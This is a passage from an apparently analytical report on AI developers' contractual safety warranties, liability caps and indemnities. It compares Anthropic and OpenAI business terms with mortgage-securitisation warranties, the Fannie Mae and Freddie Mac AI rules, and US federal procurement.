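| --- | --- | --- |
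| One contract | $288,000 | $5.76 million |
| 500 contracts | $144 million | $2.88 billion |
| 500 contracts, if leaving out the safeguard causes harm one time in five | $28.8 million | $576 million |

One capped contract would not persuade the developer to pay for the safeguard, but 174 together would. A promise that only a few large customers obtain may therefore change nothing. The last row is closer to the real decision because it accounts for the possibility that a developer that leaves out a safeguard may face no consequences. Under that assumption, even 500 capped contracts are not enough. A fixed payment for each skipped test would avoid the one-in-five reduction.

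The formula also assumes that every buyer with a good claim brings it, so these figures are on the high side.

A developer might still offer such promises to win customers. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), this is profitable when the extra revenue exceeds the combined cost of expected payouts, a reserve against an unusually bad year and administration. If these costs came to $100,000 per customer on a $2 million contract, the promise would pay for itself once it brought in about 5% more customers, ignoring the cost of serving them. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers a safety promise would bring in.

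### Care on both sides

Making the developer pay for everything, as the formula might suggest, would give the hospital group less reason to prevent harm itself, for instance by having nurses check the summaries. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is two-sided when both parties can take care and neither can fully observe the other. According to Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on, a party that could reduce harm but bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in doing so, even if the developer can reduce it more cheaply.

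Suppose a dosage error would cost $1 million and has a 30% chance of happening. The developer can cut that chance by 10 percentage points with a test, and the hospital can cut it by another 10 with nurse checks. Each precaution saves $100,000 on average. If each costs $30,000, each party will take its precaution as long as it bears more than 30% of the loss. Both will therefore act if the developer bears between 30% and 70% of the loss, but a full warranty gives the hospital no reason to check.

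If each precaution costs $60,000, both are still worth taking, but each party would take its own only if it bore more than 60% of the loss. Both cannot bear that much, so the contract would have to require the test and the nurse checks directly, which is another argument for promises about conduct. Where sharing the loss does work, Xu and colleagues favour coinsurance, in which the customer keeps a fixed share of each loss.

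Buyers can also learn something about a model from whether its developer is willing to give a warranty, as they can with a used car and its owner. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, builds on warranty research from the 1980s and argues that this signal matters more now that AI can produce a persuasive expert document for almost nothing. A polished safety report is then weak evidence that a model is safe, but a pledge to pay if the model fails is still costly for a developer that expects failures. In Bauer's analysis, how costly the pledge is depends partly on how easily anyone can prove a failure. The signal also fails when a developer is overconfident.

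The developer and the companies that build on its model also have to settle who does the safety work. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses a simpler version of this bargain, which concerns performance instead of safety. A developer and a specialist that adapts the model for one field agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in the model, and the specialist improves it further, sells it unchanged or walks away. Because the specialist can walk away, it usually gets a share of the revenue even when the two companies' costs are very different.

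The same researchers added safety and a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In one version of their game, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

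Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to meet the requirement alone. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and both companies' profits rise to 0.25. They could not reach this result through an unenforceable agreement, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed.

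An enforceable warranty might do what the regulator does here, because both companies gain when each can hold the other to its promise. A contract that places safety duties only on the downstream company seems closer to the rule that backfired. However, Laufer and colleagues did not model contract terms. Their game assumes that safer products earn more and that penalties reliably follow violations, so it leaves out much of what makes warranties hard to enforce.

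### One flaw, every contract

The 500-contract total assumes that a single flaw harms every buyer. This is a real possibility with AI, but loans don't usually fail that way, because one borrower's false address is no evidence that the next borrower's is false. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts companies that each run their own model, where a fault stays local, with companies that share one, where a fault reaches all of them at once. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers account for more than 80% of deployments.

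This could make the promises much more powerful. If each of 500 buyers had an independent 1% chance of discovering a breach, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. Other buyers could then use much of the same evidence, whereas mortgage investors had to prove their claims loan by loan. Each buyer would still have to show its own loss.

But buyers would also make their claims at the same time. Without a cap, 500 losses of $40 million total $20 billion. If the developer has only $5 billion, each buyer gets 25 cents on the dollar. With the same chances of detection and proof for the whole group, and the same discount for delay, the developer's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × $5 billion = $800 million, instead of $2.88 billion. The developer would still have a strong reason to buy a $50 million safeguard, so bankruptcy would reduce compensation before it eliminated deterrence.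 But the developer would have no financial reason to pay for a measure that reduced total losses from $20 billion to $10 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

The average yearly cost does not show this danger. Xu and colleagues imagine a shared failure that has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost each customer $50,000. For a developer with 100,000 customers, the expected cost is $50 million a year, but it would pay nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. Signing up more customers would make the yearly cost per customer steadier if their losses were independent, but a shared failure affects them all at once.

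A flaw in a model would not harm every customer equally. A flaw in medical reasoning might never affect an advertising agency, and Trout and colleagues point out that developers run several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Still, the possibility of one enormous bill gives developers a good reason to limit what they promise. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that developers' indemnities are narrow because developers refuse to accept open-ended liability for everything that customers build. Insurers are wary too, and some policies exclude large-scale outages at the main AI developers.

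A software failure in 2024 shows how little a customer might recover when a supplier has capped its liability. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the court to reject Delta's case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of the net loss.

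CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and entirely covered by insurance in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026. The incident and related matters still cost the company about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance, but none of that was for settlements with customers.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer first. A judge has allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, which would lift the cap, according to lawyers quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, more than a year and a half after the outage.

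## What AI developers promise today and how such promises weaken

A seller that fears the cost of broken promises can weaken its promises instead of refusing to make them. It can add an exception, use a vaguer verb or limit the promise to what it knew, and the contract will still contain something called a warranty. This is called warranty dilution, and it happened first in mortgage contracts.

### How a few words empty a mortgage promise

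Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set standard promises for the lenders that sold to them. In private-label deals, the parties negotiated the wording each time, and some sellers limited their promises to what they knew. In November 2008, after the private-label market had collapsed, the rating agency Moody's published a baseline set of promises for future deals. Kelbaugh and Forster, in *Moody's Criteria for Evaluating Representations and Warranties*, expected the baseline to protect investors better than the promises typical of earlier deals. They warned that limiting any promise to the seller's knowledge would make it materially weaker.

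The baseline promise on fraud has no such limit. The seller promises that nobody committed fraud or misrepresentation in making the loan, valuing the house or selling the loan. Suppose a borrower forges payslips, the lender checks them as its rules require and notices nothing, and a bank buys the loan and sells it to a trust. The bank has then broken its promise. To prove this, the trust only has to show that the payslips are false, which the borrower's employer can confirm.

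If the promise instead began with "to the best of the bank's knowledge", the bank would have kept its word because it believed the payslips, and the trust would bear the loss. Even if someone at the bank had doubts, the trust would have to prove it, probably from internal emails that it could obtain only by suing. The qualifier also discourages the bank from inspecting loans before reselling them, since it would have to answer for any fraud it found. A careful buyer would therefore define knowledge to include whatever a reasonable check would have found.

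How much a knowledge qualifier weakens the buyer's protection depends on where the false information came from. The lender's claim of ignorance would have failed for hidden second mortgages that appeared in its own records, but it might have worked for false addresses supplied by borrowers or brokers.

Even Moody's accepted some weak promises. The baseline required only that the lender had given "due consideration" to signs of whether the borrower lived in the house, such as the commuting distance and the mailing address. A lender that considered them and reached the wrong answer had kept this promise. The fraud promise would still cover a borrower who lied, but if the borrower alone was at fault, Moody's allowed the buyer's claim to expire. The buyer could lose it 18 months after the bond issue or a year after any introductory payment period ended, whichever came later. The deal had to include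 an outside review of loans that failed early. A buyer that first looked at a loan four years after the sale could easily have missed the deadline for a claim.

According to Kelbaugh and Forster, Moody's could ask for more protection against losses, assign a lower rating or decline to rate the bonds if the wording of a deal's promises fell short of the baseline. These measures came too late to affect the loans made during the boom.

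### The same edits in an AI contract

A hospital group might ask a developer for safety promises on testing, incidents and re-testing. These three promises could weaken in the same way. The weakened versions below are invented.

| What the hospital group asks for | What the developer offers | What the hospital group loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Before you use any version of the model, we will run every test in Schedule A on that version and send you the full results." | "We will use reasonable efforts to test new versions in line with our current safety policy." | The list of tests, the results, and protection if the developer rewrites its policy |
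| "If any of our staff learns that the model has contributed to a death at any customer, we will tell you within 72 hours." | "If we determine that the model caused a death at your hospital, we will tell you promptly." | News from other customers, and a deadline that starts before the developer has accepted blame |
| "We will not make a material change to the model until we have repeated the Schedule A tests." | "We will tell you about changes that we believe materially affect safety." | The tests, and any claim over a change that the developer wrongly thought harmless |

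A developer could defend some of these edits. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a large model has no undiscovered dangerous behaviour, so "we know of no such behaviour" may be the most that a buyer can expect. That promise is still useful, because a developer that hides a known fault would break it. But a developer has no excuse for limiting promises about its own conduct to what it knows, because it can always find out whether it ran a test.

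### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise business customers

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business contracts contain no safety promises. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer warrants | It has authority to sign, and signing breaks none of its own corporate rules | The service will match its documentation "in all material respects" |
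| Everything else | As is | As is |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Developer's liability outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims, with exclusions | Intellectual property claims, with exclusions |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its inputs or its breaches of the usage rules | Claims over its content, its breaches of the agreement, or the applications it builds |

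OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. Passages quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, show that fees remain non-refundable by default and that neither side is liable to the other for indirect losses.

Anthropic's warranty covers only the company's power to sign the contract, so a hospital could not use it to complain about an unsafe model. OpenAI's warranty is more useful because it covers whether the model works as documented. If the documentation gives a maximum length for a patient record and the model cannot handle a record of that length, the customer has a claim. But the warranty covers safety only as far as the documentation does. An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, extended the warranty to any documentation the company made publicly available, so a customer could have argued that it included a system card, the report that a developer publishes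 on a model's abilities and test results. The 2025 agreement instead uses a defined term, "Documentation", so the argument now depends on the definition.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI warrants that it ran particular safety tests, that its model refuses dangerous requests, or that errors stay below some rate. Anthropic expressly declines to promise accurate outputs, and OpenAI declines to promise that it will correct defects.

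Anthropic and OpenAI also make customers responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic requires customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, and to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, even though it offers a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians who use that product must always verify its information. Customers who use OpenAI's agents, which can send messages and make purchases, are responsible for what the agents do.

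The closest thing to a safety promise in Anthropic's terms is a clause in which each side agrees to obey the laws that apply to it. If a law required a developer to test its models, a customer might argue that skipping the tests also broke the contract. The customer would still have to prove its loss, and the liability cap would still apply.

The hospital group in the earlier example paid $2 million a year and faced $40 million of claims from injured patients. Under either contract, the cap would normally limit what it could recover to $2 million. It might recover less, because both developers exclude consequential losses, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach, and an arbitrator could well put the patients' claims in that category. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, so the hospital group would have to pay to switch to another model.

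OpenAI's cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent, which is what Delta is trying to prove against CrowdStrike. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though its cap applies only as far as the law allows. Anthropic also requires customers outside Europe to take disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco and bars them from joining a class action. If one flaw harmed 500 hospitals, they might share evidence informally, but they could not bring a class action.

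### When the model changes

OpenAI may update its services without asking customers. If an update "materially reduces" functionality, OpenAI must notify customers, who have five business days to decide whether to leave. Leaving requires 30 days' written notice. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered this right to leave, since the model could still do everything it did before. Five business days is also very little time for a hospital to test a replacement.

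Leaving a developer may also be expensive. When an agreement ends, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately, unless the customer ended the agreement "for cause". It is unclear whether an unwelcome update would count as cause.

Customers on Anthropic's standard terms can leave at any time, although a customer that has signed a long-term deal may have given up that freedom. In its main terms, Anthropic does not promise to keep any particular version of a model available. It can also change the terms, and changes take effect 30 days after it posts them but do not apply retroactively.

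### Data security gets real promises

By contrast, OpenAI's contract promises that the company will comply with a specified set of data security measures. An independent auditor has examined its security controls, and customers can request the latest audit report once a year. If OpenAI materially weakens the measures, customers may end the agreement. If it breaches them, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the liability cap still does.

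This is most of what the hospital group wants for safety testing: a promise about conduct, a check by an outsider and a right to leave if standards fall. So developers don't object to such promises in principle. They probably make them for security and not for safety testing because security auditors have recognised standards to work from. Anthropic, for instance, offers customers reports from SOC 2 Type II audits, which are common for companies that hold other people's data. An auditor asked to confirm that a model is safe for summarising patient records would have much less to go on. But checking whether the developer ran every test in Schedule A is closer to a security audit than to judging whether the model is safe, and it seems feasible now.

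### Copyright indemnities and their conditions

Copyright infringement is the only harm to outsiders for which both developers accept liability above the cap. If a publisher sues a customer because the model's output infringes its copyright, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages, subject to conditions.

OpenAI lists six situations in which it will not pay for claims over outputs:

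- the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- the customer disabled, ignored or did not use OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features;
- someone modified the output or used it in combination with another company's products;
- the customer had no right to use the input or the files with which it customised the model;
- the claim concerns a trademark used in trade;
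- the output came from a third party's content.

OpenAI's exception for combined products could remove much of the protection. Read literally, it applies to a vendor that displays the model's summaries inside its own record system, because the vendor is using the output in combination with a product that OpenAI did not supply. An arbitrator might read the exception more narrowly and apply it only when the combination caused the infringement. Anthropic's version is explicitly limited in this way, excluding a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the combination. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions of its services or for a feature that creates synthetic voices.

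The condition about filters is more reasonable and would be a good model for a safety indemnity. It gives both sides a reason to take care, because a customer that turns off a protection loses its cover. A developer could agree to pay for injuries caused by dosage errors as long as the hospital kept the safety filters on and had nurses check the summaries. But if the developer also copied the exception for combined products, the indemnity would be nearly worthless to hospitals, because they mostly use models through other companies' software.

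The customer's own indemnity can shift liability from the developer to the customer. Suppose a vendor builds the record summariser on an OpenAI model, a summary contains a wrong dose, and the injured patient sues OpenAI. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor must pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, without the limit of the cap, because the claim relates to an application that the vendor built. If the vendor claimed against OpenAI over the same error, it could recover at most a year's fees unless it proved gross negligence or worse.

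This obligation seems to have grown. OpenAI's older terms required customers to cover claims over their "Input". The 2025 agreement instead uses the term "Customer Content", which earlier contracts defined as both inputs and outputs. If the definition is unchanged, customers must now also cover claims over what OpenAI's own model wrote. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims over their inputs and over uses that break its rules, but not every claim about a product they build.

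### How typical these terms are

Consumer contracts are even more one-sided. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools. The tools came from a list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants read each set.

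| Term | Tools, out of 86 |
| --- | --- |
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 |
| Lets one party change the terms without the other's consent | 83 |
| Requires users to indemnify the provider | 75 |
| Tries to rule out claims for negligence | 73 |
| Cancels earlier promises and statements | 58 |
| Indemnifies users for copyright claims over outputs | 2 |

In 47 of the contracts, the provider could change the terms without giving meaningful notice. Some providers would only update the date at the top of a web page.

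These figures describe the terms ordinary users accept online. Newman and Sawicki left out several business products that rely on private contracts, as well as the AI cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They also gave a little-used tool the same weight as ChatGPT. Applying the results to businesses would be misleading. On copyright, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both give paying business customers an indemnity that almost no consumer gets.

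*Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) is more relevant to businesses. It surveys 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, for both commercial and consumer customers in the UK and the rest of Europe. It includes Chinese and European developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, and compares the contracts' terms with English and EU law.

Mack's article *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford, compares AI contracts with those for other online software, using figures from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

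| | AI vendors | Online software generally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Cap their own liability | 88% | 81% |

The 88% is the share of AI vendors that cap their liability at any amount, so it does not show how many limit it to a year's fees or some other low figure. Mack also writes that AI vendors' caps often fall below industry norms, but gives no amounts to support this. Most software companies have a cap too, so the difference of seven percentage points is little evidence that AI vendors differ from them.

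The gap in documentation warranties is much larger. By this measure OpenAI is more generous than most AI vendors, though it promises nothing about safety. Differences between the kinds of company sampled could explain some of the gap. The AI vendors may have been younger, for example. Mack had access to data from thousands of technology contracts but does not report how many involved AI or when TermScout collected them, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

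### What a large buyer can get

The US government has better terms than OpenAI's ordinary customers. In April 2026, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, approved its own version of the OpenAI agreement. Under it, agencies do not have to indemnify OpenAI. They get a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for, and OpenAI cannot suspend them merely for breaking its policies.

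The most valuable change is that the cap does not apply to "personal injury or death" resulting from OpenAI's negligence. In an older federal version, OpenAI made an exception only for injuries caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a wrong dose harmed patients at a federal veterans' hospital, and the hospital could prove that OpenAI had been negligent, it might now recover far more than a year's fees. A private hospital would have to prove gross negligence, which is much harder.

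Bargaining power explains only part of this. According to the older version, agencies have no authority to indemnify another party, so OpenAI had to give up some of its usual protection to sell to them. The largest private customers also negotiate their own deals but rarely publish the terms.

The federal agreement's only warranty is still the same sentence about documentation. The government can recover more money if things go wrong, but the agreement contains no promise about testing, incidents or changes to the model. Without a promise about testing, a hospital that shows OpenAI skipped a test must also persuade a tribunal that skipping it was negligent and caused the injury.

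### Safety policies outside the contract

A developer can change its published safety policy without anyone else's consent. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A customer that had chosen Anthropic because of those commitments could stop buying, but Anthropic's standard terms gave it no legal claim.

Anthropic's agreement leaves safety policies off its list of contract documents and replaces all other understandings between the parties about the service, so a customer can't easily argue that a published commitment was part of the deal. Customers might not even hear when a safety policy changes, because Anthropic offers to email them about updates to five legal documents, none of which is a safety policy.

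A buyer could ask for a clause that freezes the developer's safety policy, and OpenAI has already accepted similar clauses on other subjects. In the older federal contract, OpenAI agreed that material updates to its usage rules would not bind an agency without the agency's consent, unless the law required them. Its 2025 agreement bars it from materially reducing the customer's copyright protection for outputs without written consent. A similar ban on material reductions would suit a safety policy better than a complete freeze, because the developer could still add tests but could not drop them without consent.

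Developers would probably resist this much harder than the copyright clause. A company can offer each customer different copyright terms, but its customers mostly use the same models. If Anthropic had promised a single hospital group that it would keep its commitments to pause, it could not have dropped them for anyone else without breaching that contract. One determined buyer could therefore protect all the others. That would benefit the public, but it gives a developer a strong reason to refuse the clause, or to cap its liability so low that it can afford to break the promise.

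### What reaches the end of the chain

The hospital usually buys from a vendor, which bears the risk if it promises more than the developer has promised it. Suppose the hospital group pays a vendor $2 million a year, and the vendor spends $500,000 of that on a developer's model. To win the contract, the vendor warrants at most one dosage error per 1,000 records and accepts unlimited liability. The model then makes five errors per 1,000 records, and the hospital group loses $40 million.

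The vendor owes $40 million. Under terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, it would have no warranty from the developer about dosage errors. Even if the developer had given it the same warranty it gave the hospital group, a cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $500,000, leaving it with a loss of $39.5 million. A small vendor would go bankrupt, and the hospital group would recover only part of its money. A cautious vendor would avoid this risk by promising the hospital group only what the developer promised it, which at present includes nothing on safety.

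The chain also reduces what a breach costs the developer. The developer expected to pay $288,000 under a $2 million cap, but would expect to pay only $72,000 under a $500,000 cap, although the harm to patients is the same.

A buyer's claim over an AI system is likely to get no further than the vendor, because the company that trained the model has promised the least of any company in the supply chain. When mortgages were resold, each buyer could claim against its seller, all the way back to the company that had approved the loan.

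### Models with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The user may pay nothing and never sign a contract with the developer, so there may be no fees to refund and often no promise to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% used permissive open-source licences and 15% had no explicit licence. The two most common permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 286 of the 500 models. Under both, the model comes "as is", without any warranty.

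Nearly all of the models came with a model card, a page describing the model and its performance, and about three quarters of the cards had sections on safety. But Chae and colleagues found that these sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of testing. Even if a buyer got such a card into a contract, it would gain little, because a developer can hardly breach a general warning.

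A developer cannot alter the copy of an open-weight model that a company has downloaded, so the company can test that copy once and rely on the results for as long as it uses the model in the same way. But the company has to pay for the tests itself, and if they miss a fault, it will probably have nobody to claim against.

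## Which buyers can impose safety terms

Developers leave safety promises out of their standard terms, so a buyer that wants one has to negotiate it and be able to enforce it. After the housing crash, for example, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held much the same kinds of promises about the quality of mortgages as private mortgage trusts did, but they were far better placed to collect compensation when those promises were broken.

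### Why lenders paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

McCoy and Wachter explain that the promises made to the two companies used standard wording, so courts ruled more often on what each promise meant, which made later claims cheaper to bring. An investor in a private trust might have to argue over a sentence that no judge had ever interpreted.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also stop buying from a lender. Suppose a lender sells Fannie Mae 1,200 loans a year and earns $3,000 on each, or $3.6 million. Fannie Mae demands that the lender buy back ten defective loans, at a loss of $70,000 each. The lender's lawyers think they could defeat half of the claims in court and save $350,000. The lender would be foolish to sue, because Fannie Mae could stop buying its loans, which earn the lender about ten times that amount every year. A private trust couldn't make this threat because it had bought its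 pool of loans at the start and had no future purchases to withhold.

The federal government backed both companies. Their regulator had controlled them since 2008 and wanted to maximise their assets, so it had a reason to pursue old claims.

The government had an even stronger remedy for loans insured by its own Federal Housing Administration. Lenders in the agency's main programme certified each loan, and certified every year that their quality controls followed its rules. Under the False Claims Act, a lender that knowingly submitted a false claim owed three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $11,000. A $70,000 loss could therefore cost the lender at least $215,000. The Justice Department sued the five largest mortgage originators in 2011. It recovered more than $5 billion from all housing and mortgage fraud cases between January 2009 and October 2015.

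The Act also covers other companies that sell to the federal government. A developer that knowingly gave an agency false test results to win a contract could face the same triple damages, which no private customer could claim for an ordinary breach.

### Why private investors found it harder

Suppose a private trust has issued $1 billion of bonds, and a $1 million investigation would recover $40 million from the seller. A pension fund that holds 1% of the bonds would receive roughly $400,000, so it would lose money if it paid for the investigation alone. If holders of 25% of the bonds split the cost in proportion to their holdings, the fund would pay $40,000 and gain roughly $360,000.

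Investors typically needed that 25% anyway before they could push the trustee to make a claim. The fund therefore had to find other investors with $240 million of bonds, without a public list of owners, and persuade them to vote. Many would have preferred to wait, since they would share in the recovery whether or not they helped. McCoy and Wachter note that some groups did reach the threshold, but Fannie Mae didn't need other investors' votes.

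A hospital with its own AI contract doesn't need a vote either, but it shares the pension fund's free-rider problem. If it pays to investigate a flaw in a model, hundreds of other customers can benefit from the findings without contributing.

### What the two companies now require of lenders that use AI

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have begun to set terms for AI. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced new AI rules in the guide that binds its sellers and its servicers, the companies that collect borrowers' payments. Fannie Mae followed with a letter to its lenders, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

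The table gives the letter's original April text. Fannie Mae's *Servicing Policy Communications* lists the letter as updated on 21 October. For Freddie Mac's rules, the table relies on summaries by two law firms, Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* and Harris Beach Murtha's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, published by Best Law Firms.

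| | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 3 March 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Policies | Senior management must approve them | An owner must review them every year |
| Audits | Regular internal and external audits against named standards | None specified |
| Monitoring | For worsening performance, bias and security problems | Left to the lender's own tolerance for risk |
| Information | Lender must describe its AI and safeguards on request | The same |
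| Indemnity | Lender covers Freddie Mac's losses from the lender's use of AI | None in the letter |

Freddie Mac's indemnity is the most important difference. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) ranks it above everything else in the rules because it puts the financial risk of an AI failure on the lender. The indemnity also covers more than a put-back, which requires a false statement about a particular loan. If a lender's chatbot treated applicants unfairly and one of them sued Freddie Mac, the lender would have to pay even if it had described every loan accurately.

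Freddie Mac can also refuse to buy a loan, or return it, if the lender can't show that it governed its AI tools properly, according to Ncontracts' *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026). On this reading, Freddie Mac could do so even if the tools worked, which would be close to a fixed charge for skipping an agreed test. But Ncontracts sells vendor-management software, so it has an interest in describing the rule as strict.

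A lender that repeatedly ignores the rules could lose the ability to sell loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae. Freddie Mac's *Multifamily Seller/Servicer Guide* (2025), a separate guide for loans on apartment buildings, reserves the company's right to suspend or terminate a seller. Fannie Mae's letter has no penalties of its own, but it requires lenders to comply with their existing contract, and Fannie Mae can also stop buying from a lender.

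These requirements give lenders a strong reason to have the right documents, but it is less clear that they will make lenders' AI safer. The standards that Cooley names for Freddie Mac's audits, NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, cover information security, so a lender could pass both audits while its software misread one payslip in twenty. The mortgage boom also showed that a buyer can leave a strong right unused for years if the loans are performing well.

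### Whether the rules reach a model developer

The rules don't bind AI developers directly. Fannie Mae's April text requires lenders to manage their vendors' and subcontractors' use of AI under terms "no less protective" than its own, and it doesn't mention the companies that train the models. A lender that bought Claude directly could treat Anthropic as a vendor, but Anthropic might reply that it supplies the AI and the lender uses it. Freddie Mac's rules on third parties cover AI inside vendors' products, with a similar practical result, according to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits*.

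The security requirements for vendors are more specific. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-13* (2025) requires lenders to ensure that any related third party that handles protected information or supports critical services maintains SOC 2 Type 2 compliance and provides the reports on request. Anthropic already offers such reports, so it would have little new to do even if the rule applied to it. Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* (2025), which the AI letter makes compulsory, also covers incidents at a lender's suppliers. Its examples include ransomware and hijacked business email, which are different kinds of faults from a model giving wrong answers.

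The demands have at least reached the vendors. In *IR Readiness for New Freddie Mac AI/ML Guidelines*, the vendor Informative Research tells lenders how it will comply. KPMG expects lenders to want contractual proof from their vendors, and in National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance In Mortgage Banking* (2026), a mortgage lawyer advises lenders to obtain audit rights, testing evidence, notice of changes, incident reports and information about subcontractors. The hospital group wanted similar commitments from a developer, but vendors on standard terms have no such promises from developers to pass on.

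David Rogove, who founded a loan-processing company and now runs an AI company, writes in Chrisman Commentary's *The AI You Cannot See Is Still Your Problem* (2026) that a lender sent his company a thorough questionnaire in 2019 on security, insurance and subcontractors. It included no questions about what the software did with the data. Lenders now have to ask about this, he writes, but a vendor may not know the answer if part of its technology comes from a subcontractor.

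Rogove expects lenders to require mortgage brokers next to disclose the AI tools they use. Many brokers would unintentionally give wrong answers, because they would think of ChatGPT and forget the AI inside their customer database. If Rogove is right, lenders will direct some of their pressure at brokers, who are easier to influence than developers but have no say in how developers test their models.

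Losses are also hard to recover from companies further up the supply chain. In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a vendor's income calculator, which runs on a developer's model. The model overstates the income of 100 borrowers, 30 of them default, and Freddie Mac loses $70,000 on each default.

| Claim | Most it could recover |
| --- | --- |
| Freddie Mac against the lender, under the indemnity | $2.1 million |
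| Lender against the vendor, capped at a year's fees | $200,000 |
| Vendor against the developer, capped at a year's fees | $40,000 |

The developer would pay less than 2% of the loss, and probably nothing under standard terms. The indemnity still gives the lender a reason to choose its tools carefully, which may be all Freddie Mac wants.

The two companies could go further. Freddie Mac can already contract directly with companies that work for lenders, using its *Related Third Party Agreement* (2024). It could also refuse loans assessed with any model whose developer hadn't supplied agreed test results. This rule would bind all its lenders, so none could win business from the others by accepting an untested model, as lax lenders did in the boom by ignoring loan-to-value ceilings. A developer might still choose to give up the mortgage business rather than supply the results.

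The two companies also may not have imposed the lender rules on their own initiative. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had given them guidance on managing AI risk in *AB 2022-02* (2022), and the lawyer in National Mortgage Professional sees the lender rules as an extension of that guidance. Ordinary buyers have no regulator pushing them to make demands, and few have as much power over their suppliers.

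### Federal agencies

The US government buys directly from developers as well as through resellers, and it can write its own terms. It has already obtained a better liability clause from OpenAI than ordinary customers get, but it did not obtain a promise about testing.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also issued memorandum M-25-22, which sets rules for federal agencies buying AI. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The memorandum encourages agencies to test and monitor the AI they buy, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI before deploying it for uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies may need the developer's help to do this.

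The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* comes closer to a put-back. It requires new federal contracts for large language models to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the model. In December 2025, OMB told agencies how to apply the order, including which documents to request from vendors, such as their acceptable use policy and model card.

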